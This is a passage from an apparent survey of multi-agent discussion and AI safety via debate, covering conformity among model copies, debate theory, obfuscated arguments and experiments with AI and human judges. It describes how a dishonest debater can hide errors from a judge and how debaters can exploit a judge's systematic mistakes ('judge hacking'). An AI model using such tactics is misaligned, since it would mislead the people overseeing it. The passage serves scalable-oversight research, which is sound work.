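Hu and colleagues assume that at least one first response fits the true explanation better than it fits any other explanation. They prove that a group with such a response has higher expected accuracy in the next round than a group without one. The group could still do worse than it did before talking, but under some further conditions, they prove that discussion also beats a vote on the first answers. Neither result applies to questions that every copy gets wrong.

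Estornell and Liu use nearly the same mathematics to reach more pessimistic conclusions. If all the copies have the same parameters, the chance that another round changes which explanation they find most likely goes to zero as the number of copies grows. If enough responses repeat one idea, that idea outweighs the others and even the question itself. The more copies share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy after discussion. So whether the survey wins out depends on how strong it is and how many copies repeat the rival answer, and the equation alone doesn't show which will have more influence on real questions.

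In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the urn but change two of its assumptions. First, they sample more answers than they need and start the discussion from a set with as many different answers as possible, which makes the right one more likely to be present. The updating rule stays the same. Their proof assumes that a discussion does at least as well when it starts with more distinct answers, and that won't always be true. If eight copies out of ten are right and the other two give different wrong answers, a varied set of five contains three right answers, so the right answer's share falls from 80% to 60%. For the cod, the same step would raise the parasite's share from 10% to 20%, which helps only if the parasite was to blame.

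The other change is to the updating rule. Each copy states its confidence from 0 to 10, and confident answers count for more. In the urn with three right balls and two wrong ones, suppose a right answer adds two balls and a wrong one still adds one. The average belief after one answer becomes

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63

If the wrong answers were the confident ones, it would fall to about 0.57. The result depends on copies being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question, and in Althoubi's tests weighting votes by confidence barely helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore use questions with known answers to train the model to state its confidence accurately and to take account of other copies' confidence. They report that this method beat both ordinary discussion and a plain vote on six tests. An agency with no answer key would have to rely on the training carrying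 over to its own kind of question.

Yoa and colleagues have one copy answer alone, then consult others, one at a time, only if its token probabilities suggest that it is unsure. They report that this is about as accurate as using a full group and takes little more computation than one copy. Their proof that this helps assumes that consulting does no harm when none of the consulted copies has the right answer, but copies sometimes talk one another out of right answers.

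### Giving up right answers

Wynn and colleagues recorded how groups of three copies voted before and after discussion. They used 100 questions from MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and 100 from CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday multiple-choice questions. They repeated the experiment five times.

| Three copies of | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
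| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |

The two weaker models lost accuracy in five cases out of six. GPT-4o-mini's changes are small enough to be due to chance, so discussion may harm better models less. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

Across the groups tested, including mixtures of models, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. One mixed group was asked how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on an even number twice in a row. GPT-4o-mini first gave the correct answer, 25 percentage points. After reading the other models' work, it wrongly put the chance of the second roll being even at one in three and changed its answer to 33.33.

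Whether discussion changes more answers for the worse than for the better depends partly on how many were right to begin with, as it does with a judge that overturns majorities. Suppose five copies answer 100 questions and get 350 of the 500 answers right. If they then abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 20% of the wrong ones, they lose 35 and gain 30. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, even though a wrong answer was twice as likely to be corrected as a right one was to be abandoned. More changes for the worse therefore don't necessarily mean that copies find bad arguments more convincing than good ones.

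Some of the changes happen simply because a copy goes along with the majority. Estornell and Liu showed models eleven prepared responses and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. In their other tests, six copies of one model mostly did better after a discussion than a single copy did alone. For GPT-3.5, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53% to 88%. They didn't compare this with a vote among the six first answers, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the discussion.

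The tests of Choi and of Wynn may understate the value of discussion, since every copy had the same question and nothing else to read. The same limit applied in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where three copies of GPT-5.5, a newer model, discussed whether a claim followed from a fixed set of documents. They were told to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Discussion could not give them a source that none of them had, and it did not consistently help or hurt. The fisheries agency's copies searched separately, and one found a survey that the rest had missed. Discussion can help more in that situation, but how much more is largely untested.

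### Conformity among copies of the same kind

Copies may also defer more readily if they know the others are like them. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open models questions along with answers from seven supposed peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. Models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials when the prompt did not identify the peers, 16.7% when it described them as belonging to the model's own group, and 7.6% when it put them in another group.

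The 16.7% averages three ways of defining a group: an arbitrary colour, being an AI rather than a human, and belonging to the same model family. The last, which is closest to a discussion among copies, gave a rise of 16.4%. With only twelve models, that rise could be chance, though ten of them did conform more to their own family. A meaningless label, "Group Blue", had the same average effect, so the models weren't simply judging related models' answers to be more reliable.

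Adding one peer from the same group who gave the right answer hardly helped, leaving the figure at 16.4%. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. If models behave like this in real discussions, the copy with the survey can't rely on its example to stop the others from following the majority.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved the baseline to 6.7%. The rate was 8.1% with peers from their own group, a difference that could also be due to chance. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a copy more than hiding the labels would, but hiding them takes no extra work. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models playing characters accepted wrong answers more often from characters like their own, and that this preference almost vanished when the researchers removed the descriptions. The agency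 should present the answers without saying that they come from copies of the same model.

### What to record

Copies that have talked may agree only because some of them followed the rest. The agency should therefore save every copy's first answer before any copy sees another's, and hold a vote using those answers. Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting independent judgments before discussion.

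It should then log every change of answer, with the round, the old and new answers, and the reason the copy gave. On test questions with an answer key, the log shows how often copies abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. Comparing the votes before and after the discussion shows how many wrong verdicts became right and how many right ones became wrong.

Nobody can say whether a changed answer to the cod question is right or wrong, but the agency can see whether copies moved towards or away from the leading answer, and whether they moved after reading something new. If nine copies switch to the parasite answer and cite the survey, they may be mistaken, but the agency can check the survey. The lone copy has probably deferred to the others if it drops the parasite answer and says only that they made good points.

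A copy's stated reason may not be its real one, so the agency could test the explanation on fresh copies. It would show some the survey without the count of answers, and others the count without the survey. If seeing the count alone leads copies to blame overfishing, the final agreement adds little evidence beyond the original six votes. If the leading answer changed during the discussion, a person should read the part where it changed before accepting either answer.

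## Debate before a judge: the rules and the theory

A copy that notices a mistake during a discussion gains nothing by continuing to point it out, and it may give way to the majority. Debate gives it a reason to persist, because it earns a reward if it convinces a judge that the other copy is wrong.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game as follows:

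1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, then picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

One model plays both sides, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. The judge is a person, or a second model trained to predict that person's decisions. The game is mainly for training. Once trained, the model can answer questions by stopping after step 2.

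The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each looks for the one reply that most weakens the other's case instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, so the debate follows a single line of argument and stays short. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would be conceding that she couldn't defend Alaska, and she should lose.

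Debaters in this version choose their own answers and can choose the same one, although some later experiments assign the answers. They can also answer that nobody can tell, which may be the right answer to the cod question. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward that answer only if the debater can defend it, because debate would be useless if "nobody can tell" always won.

### Why copies might make good critics

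If Alice wins with probability *P*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *P*, so whatever hurts her case helps his by the same amount. Their equal ability also matters, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute, whereas a copy of Alice can draw on the same knowledge she used to build her argument. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to spot, though perhaps still hard to refute in front of the judge.

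Rewarding both copies for honesty may not be safer, because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, and the two could earn the reward by telling the same false story.

But opposed rewards don't give the copies different knowledge. If the model is wrong about the temperatures that cod can survive, Bob will probably miss that error in Alice's argument, even though he has a reason to look for flaws.

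The case for debate rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. It depends on six premises:

1. Any argument for a false answer contains at least one false step.
2. The opponent can find that step.
3. The opponent can hold the debate to that step, so that the liar can't change the subject.
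4. The judge can tell that the step is false without following the rest of the argument.
5. The judge gives the win to whoever exposes a false step, however persuasive the other steps are.
6. An honest debater can defend every step of an argument for a true answer.

If all six hold, telling the truth is the best way to win, but none of them is certain. A misleading argument can consist entirely of true statements if the unstated step from them to the conclusion is false, so the rules have to let the opponent attack that step too. A judge who found one of Bob's points moving may keep believing him after Alice shows that another was misleading. Training could also fail to settle on honest play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to catch lies, and then one of them starts winning by lying again.

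### Narrowing a long calculation to one step

Suppose eight boats land 12, 7, 9, 14, 5, 11, 8 and 6 tonnes of cod, a total of 72 tonnes. The judge has time to look up only one boat's record. Alice claims the total is 75, and Bob disputes it.

| Round | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight boats: 75 | Boats 1–4: 42; boats 5–8: 33 | Boats 5–8 |
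| 2 | Boats 5–8: 33 | Boats 5–6: 16; boats 7–8: 17 | Boats 7–8 |
| 3 | Boats 7–8: 17 | Boat 7: 8; boat 8: 9 | Boat 8 |

The judge looks up boat 8, finds 6 tonnes and gives Bob the win. Alice could have hidden the extra three tonnes elsewhere, but her two figures must always add up to the one Bob challenged, so when that figure is wrong, at least one of the two is also wrong. If she had claimed 72 and given true figures throughout, the judge would have found a record that supported her whichever figures Bob challenged.

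Each round halves the number of boats in dispute. Eight boats take three rounds, and a million would take 20. The judge checks one addition per round and one record at the end. Irving and colleagues use this method to count the primes up to some huge number. In that case, the judge's last task is to test whether a single number is prime.

In a calculation where each step builds on the one before, Alice states the intermediate result at the halfway point and Bob says which half contains the error. That works only if no step involves chance. If Alice had to simulate 100 coin tosses, she could report 100 heads, and no single toss would look wrong.

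The cod question is harder to divide into parts. A debate might narrow it to whether the diseased fish in the survey came from the bay, which the judge could look up. But the verdict also depends on how much weight the survey should get relative to the catch records. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works if the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

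### The comparison with PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, where the number of steps grows with the length *n* of the question at a manageable rate, such as *n*² or *n*³ rather than 2ⁿ. If one debater supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle any problem in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

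Now let Bob reply. Alice should win if she can make a statement *x* such that, whatever reply *y* Bob gives, the judge *H* sides with her on the question *q*:

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge settle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow at a manageable rate with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

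A computer could work out who should win by trying every possible debate in turn. This would take an astronomical number of tries but little memory, because the computer only has to remember the debate it is trying. The judge doesn't have to try every debate, because two good debaters go straight to the line of argument that matters. Similarly, an amateur who can't tell who is winning a game of Go can watch two experts finish it and count the score.

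Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a quick judge with which debate gives the right answer, provided the debaters play perfectly and the judge follows its rule without error. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates this as a guarantee that the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy if and only if the answer is correct. Irving and colleagues call the comparison between debate and PSPACE an analogy, and don't expect real models to solve every problem in that class.

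Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the claimed result and the two inputs. For a calculation with *s* operations, that comes to

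log₂ *s* + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million operations.

For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input. The paper gives this figure for all problems, however complex, but the formula gives about 43 if the number of operations is the square of the input's length, which is a trillion. Both figures are tiny by comparison, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open whether judging debates between language models would require so little reading.

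### Questioning a separate copy

A debater can avoid refutation by using words with two meanings. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is right on some reading of "between", and she can choose the reading after she hears the challenge.

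In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this tactic as one of the problems they found in debates between people about physics. They introduced cross-examination in 2020 as a remedy. Software saves a copy of Alice whenever she makes a statement, and Bob can later ask that copy what she meant. Here, he asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which count he plans to challenge, so it can't pick the reading that avoids his challenge. If it says yes, Alice has counted 5 twice, and if it says no, only 7 is left and her second count is wrong. If Alice contradicts the copy, Bob can quote its answer to the judge.

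Disagreement between copies is useful evidence that Alice has changed her story, but copies also disagree by chance, so Bob should question several before he accuses her.

Police use the same idea when they question suspects in separate rooms. Complexity theorists study it as an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions provers with unlimited power. With one prover, the verifier can check any problem in PSPACE. With two provers who can't communicate, it can check any problem in NEXP, as László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991. NEXP is probably larger than PSPACE, and includes problems whose solutions can be so long that reading them takes exponential time. In theory, adding cross-examination to debate also extends what the judge can check from PSPACE to NEXP.

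The provers in these proofs may agree on a story beforehand, but they can't tell each other what the verifier asked. Copies of a model fit that description because their shared parameters act like a story agreed in advance and the developer can keep their contexts separate. Debate adds an opponent who may know which questions to ask.

### Errors that neither side can find

So far, Bob has always known which half of Alice's argument was wrong, because with eight boats he can add up the figures himself. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose error neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

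One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob can use a standard test to prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which nobody has managed to do. He can only tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof.

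Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics debates worried them more, where they thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

They also give a method in formal logic for defending a false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that seems equally likely to be true or false, then asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. Alice can split each assertion in a similar way, again leaving exactly one false piece. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. If Bob has to guess at every round, he reaches the false one with probability 1/1,024. Otherwise, the judge sees a true statement and sides with Alice.

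Long honest arguments can look just like obfuscated ones, and Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell them apart. A judge who trusts any argument that survives a few checks will accept obfuscated arguments, while a judge who is persuaded by "there must be an error somewhere" will also reject honest ones.

Some researchers conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have written out in full for a checker. Random checks work if a false argument must contain many errors. If at least 5% of its steps are wrong, checking 60 random steps will find an error at least 95% of the time. But if one wrong step in 1,024 is enough to reach a false conclusion, 60 random checks will find it only about 6% of the time.

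### Debate with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require debate to be efficient for the honest debater as well as the judge. The honest debater must be able to win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Their definition uses two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the right answer is yes, an honest debater arguing for yes must get a yes verdict with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does. If the right answer is no, an honest debater arguing for no must keep the probability of a yes verdict to at most *s*.

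One theoretical analysis of debate treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult but can't look inside. The theorem that one prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE fails when a calculation depends on a black box. Making two provers compete avoids this problem.

Their basic theorem applies to a calculation that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory. An honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the judge needs on the order of *S* log *T*. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the calculation is. To check a contract, for example, a person would read the same number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. Further theorems cover human judgements that vary at random and solutions that the debaters propose themselves.

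The theorems assume that the model can write out its reasoning in steps that careful people could check if they had enough time. The honest debater can then follow the calculation to find the error instead of guessing where it is. But an expert might base an opinion about the cod on years of reading and be unable to write out the reasoning in such steps. Barnes and Christiano expected this to be common, because experts often rely on concepts they trust from experience but can't easily justify to a layperson.

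The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits it with progress on the problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, without having to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. For RSA-2048, Bob can give each of Alice's two statements a probability of 50%, which is too low to support her conclusion. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't reliably show whether a given figure is too high or too low.

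The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument from many separate surveys could be stable if no single survey mattered much, but a proof with 1,000 essential steps is not. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99% and treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.004%, so Alice could be right and still be unable to win.

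### When the judge makes mistakes

The theorems for doubly-efficient debate take human judgement as the standard of correctness. If people are wrong about a step, a debate that works as intended will repeat their mistake.

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict removes most of the judge's mistakes if they are random and the honest debater usually wins. It doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

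Suppose the judge of the catch records always misreads boat 8's 6 tonnes as 9. Alice can claim 75 tonnes and win, even if Bob makes the right challenge in every round. If she claims the true total of 72, Bob can lead the debate to boat 8 and beat her. A judge that misreads one record in a thousand can give the wrong verdict on every total that includes that record. The debaters have a reason to look for such records, because they are rewarded for winning, not for being right. Training on that reward can lead to judge hacking, where a model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

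AI judges make errors that lean in one direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the three best judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong solution. That share depends on how many of the solutions were wrong, but a debater defending a wrong answer could benefit from such a tendency.

According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges each misread a different boat's record, at least two of them will read the disputed record correctly. Three copies of one judge would probably all misread the same record, and even judges from different models may share some errors.

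A judge that is a copy of the debaters can still be useful when each small step is easy for the model. The model may lose track of a long calculation but still be able to check a single addition, which is all the judge has to do in the debate. The guarantee fails if the model is wrong about the step. Alice then uses the false step in good faith, Bob doesn't challenge it, and the judge accepts it.

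A copy may also be easier to mislead than another judge, since the debaters share its parameters and may be able to predict which arguments it will accept. Irving and colleagues worried that a human judge who already believed a false opening statement might never be argued out of it. A copy judging the cod debate would probably lean towards overfishing from the start. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests in which debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, an advantage a copy wouldn't normally have.

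*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a correct verdict and accurate statements don't determine what else the transcript conveys, so the judge can still form a false impression of something else. For example, Alice might correctly establish that overfishing destroyed the cod but select her evidence so that the agency blames the wrong fleet.

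## Debate before a judge: the experiments

The theory of debate assumes that the debaters have learned to win. Most experiments so far have instead used people, or ordinary models told to argue. They measure whether a judge does better after reading an argument, and they usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

### Early results

Debate first did well when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from the judge but not from the debaters, and debate then beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) had strong AI models debate before weaker ones that couldn't see the passage. Debate helped again,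 especially when the debaters had been optimised to persuade. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain came from debaters finding the relevant evidence rather than from the judge checking claims better.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and questions with images, with no information hidden from the judge. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than when information was hidden. According to Carro and colleagues, debate without hidden information was little better than asking the judge the question directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

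Some of these comparisons were also biased in favor of debate. If the experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, a judge that always trusts the consultant will be right only 50% of the time. In "open" consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer, which makes a fairer baseline.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy and hid nothing. In their version of debate, one copy of a model (the proposer) answers a problem and a second copy (the critic) says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The critic may agree with the proposer and both can win, so this version is less adversarial than the game in the theory.

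The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct, and a hidden grid gave the correct answer to each puzzle.

Most of the proposed answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For the answers that are right, let *h* be the number the judge correctly accepts, *m* the number it wrongly rejects and *f* the number of wrong answers it accepts. The F1 score is

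2*h* / (2*h* + *m* + *f*)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong answers. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 scores are 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

The gains below are in hundredths of macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

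| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate over consultancy | One critique over the answer alone | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
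| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the other two, the differences could be due to chance, though the tests could have missed a gain of three to five points. The first result also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of all cases with a consultant and in 8.3% with a debate. It hardly ever rejected a right answer in either format.

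The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree (a branching structure) of *n* points in which certain sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program refused totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reran the examples from the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried three points with a total of 3, and saw that the program should have refused that total.

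The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, rejected the critic's correct objection that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge's reply included a table that wrongly showed the program handling 0 as a special case, and gave 99% confidence that the program was right.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each pairing, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and Claude Opus rather than a person labelled how the judges reasoned. Still, the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss easily.

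### How much a critique can add

Some arithmetic helps explain the first condition. The judge and the critic each call an answer right or wrong, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is correct. Let *d* be the share of answers on which they would disagree if they worked separately, and *q* the share of those on which the critic is correct. After reading the critique, the judge adopts a share *r* of the critic's correct verdicts and a share *w* of its mistaken ones. If the judge never changes its mind when the critic agrees with it, its accuracy changes by

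*d* × (*qr* − (1 − *q*)*w*)

A judge that always follows the critic has *r* = *w* = 1. Its gain is *d*(2*q* − 1), which equals the critic's lead over the judge. The successful judges came close to this, scoring within three points of their critics.

A judge that can tell good objections from bad ones could gain even from a critic no better than itself. Suppose the judge and the critic disagree on 20 answers out of 100, and each is right on 10 of those 20. If the judge adopts seven of the critic's correct verdicts and three of its mistaken ones, it gets four more answers right than it would have alone. If it adopts five of each, it gains nothing.

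Real judges don't always keep their verdict when the critic agrees with it. In another task, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the previous line of code prevented.

### A judge that is a copy of the debaters

A judge with the same parameters as the critic should have about the same skill, so *q* will usually be near one half. Such a judge seems to gain only if the critic has done work or seen information that the judge hasn't. This is an inference from the five pairings, all of which had a weaker judge. A critic that tries an awkward input and reports the result gives the judge something to check, while one that has only read the answer and formed an opinion adds little more than another vote. If the fisheries agency held a debate about the cod, a critic that had found the survey of diseased fish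 could help a judge that hadn't seen it, even though they were copies.

Elasky and colleagues did run one direct test. They kept the transcripts from the programming tasks and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, so that one model filled all three roles. These are its macro-F1 scores:

| What the judge read | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| The answer and its author's defence (consultancy) | 0.805 | 0.820 |
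| The answer and one critique | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| The full debate | 0.837 | 0.839 |

A single critique from a copy raised the judge's score by about five points with either prompt. Full debate beat consultancy by 3.3 points with the original prompt and by 1.9 points with the simpler one, though the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance.

A critic can therefore help a judge that is a copy of the same model, but perhaps not because of the debate. From the counts in the paper, the critic's own verdicts on these problems score about 0.86. The critic was already better than the judge, and using its verdict directly would have done as well as passing it to the judge. The judge's instructions were more sceptical than the critic's, but simplifying them didn't raise the judge's score when it saw only the answer, so the reason for the critic's lead isn't clear. No condition had the judge check the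 answer a second time without a critic, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

With a critique to read, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.846, the same as the stronger judge. The stronger judge did much better when both saw only the answer.

The proposer and critic in these experiments were always the same model, so the results also show how many errors a copy misses as a critic. Critics accepted between 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 53% (gpt-oss-120B) of the proposer's wrong answers. In the cases the researchers reviewed, the critic had usually adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within it. On the cod question, such a critic might check every figure in the overfishing argument without considering whether the fish were ill.

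### Rebuttals and second advocates

Speeches after the critic's opening statement had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after that statement as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the weakest pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no clear gain in accuracy.

Stopping after one critique also costs less. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, excluding the cost of the proposer's answer, Claude Opus costs $0.76 per puzzle with one critique and $1.55 with the full debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, the figures are 2.1 and 5.9 cents per problem. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which these experiments didn't include.

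Giving the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer, changed Qwen3.5-35B's score by an insignificant 2.1 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6, so the benefit of a critic didn't come merely from the extra text.

### People and AI models as judges

Whether debate helps may also depend on what the judge believes beforehand. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and then given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

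The five experiments with people had 507 participants in all, none of them experts. The main result comes from 92 of them, who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who first chose the false statement, 19 switched to the true one, while only 4 of the 38 who first chose the true statement switched away from it.

After consultancy, 16 of the 80 participants switched to the true statement and 18 switched to the false one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after a debate.

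The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than chance, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. In two other experiments, people read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was conclusive by itself. When the researchers afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

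AI judges had mixed results on the same debates:

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had fewer wrong answers that debate could correct and more right answers that it could change. Every AI judge was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, though Gemma's score then fell sharply.

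The small models did badly largely because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true statement's argument came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. A debate can therefore lower a judge's accuracy even if neither debater says anything persuasive.

Carro and colleagues told half of their AI judges to hold a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the other half to hold the true one. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs, raising its accuracy from 4% to 20%. The prompt asked judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave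 them good reason, so they may have kept some false beliefs just because they were told to.

### Panels of identical judges

One possible remedy for an unreliable AI judge is to use several. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned each copy a belief. A bare majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half.

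None of the panels gained significantly from the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. With three judges voting independently, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%. Panels with a true-belief majority improved from 89% to 95%, while those with a false-belief majority stayed at 12%. The overall figure is near 50% because of how the researchers composed the panels, so we can infer little from it about copies left to make their own errors. But in this test, reading a debate didn't correct a false belief that most of a panel's members shared.

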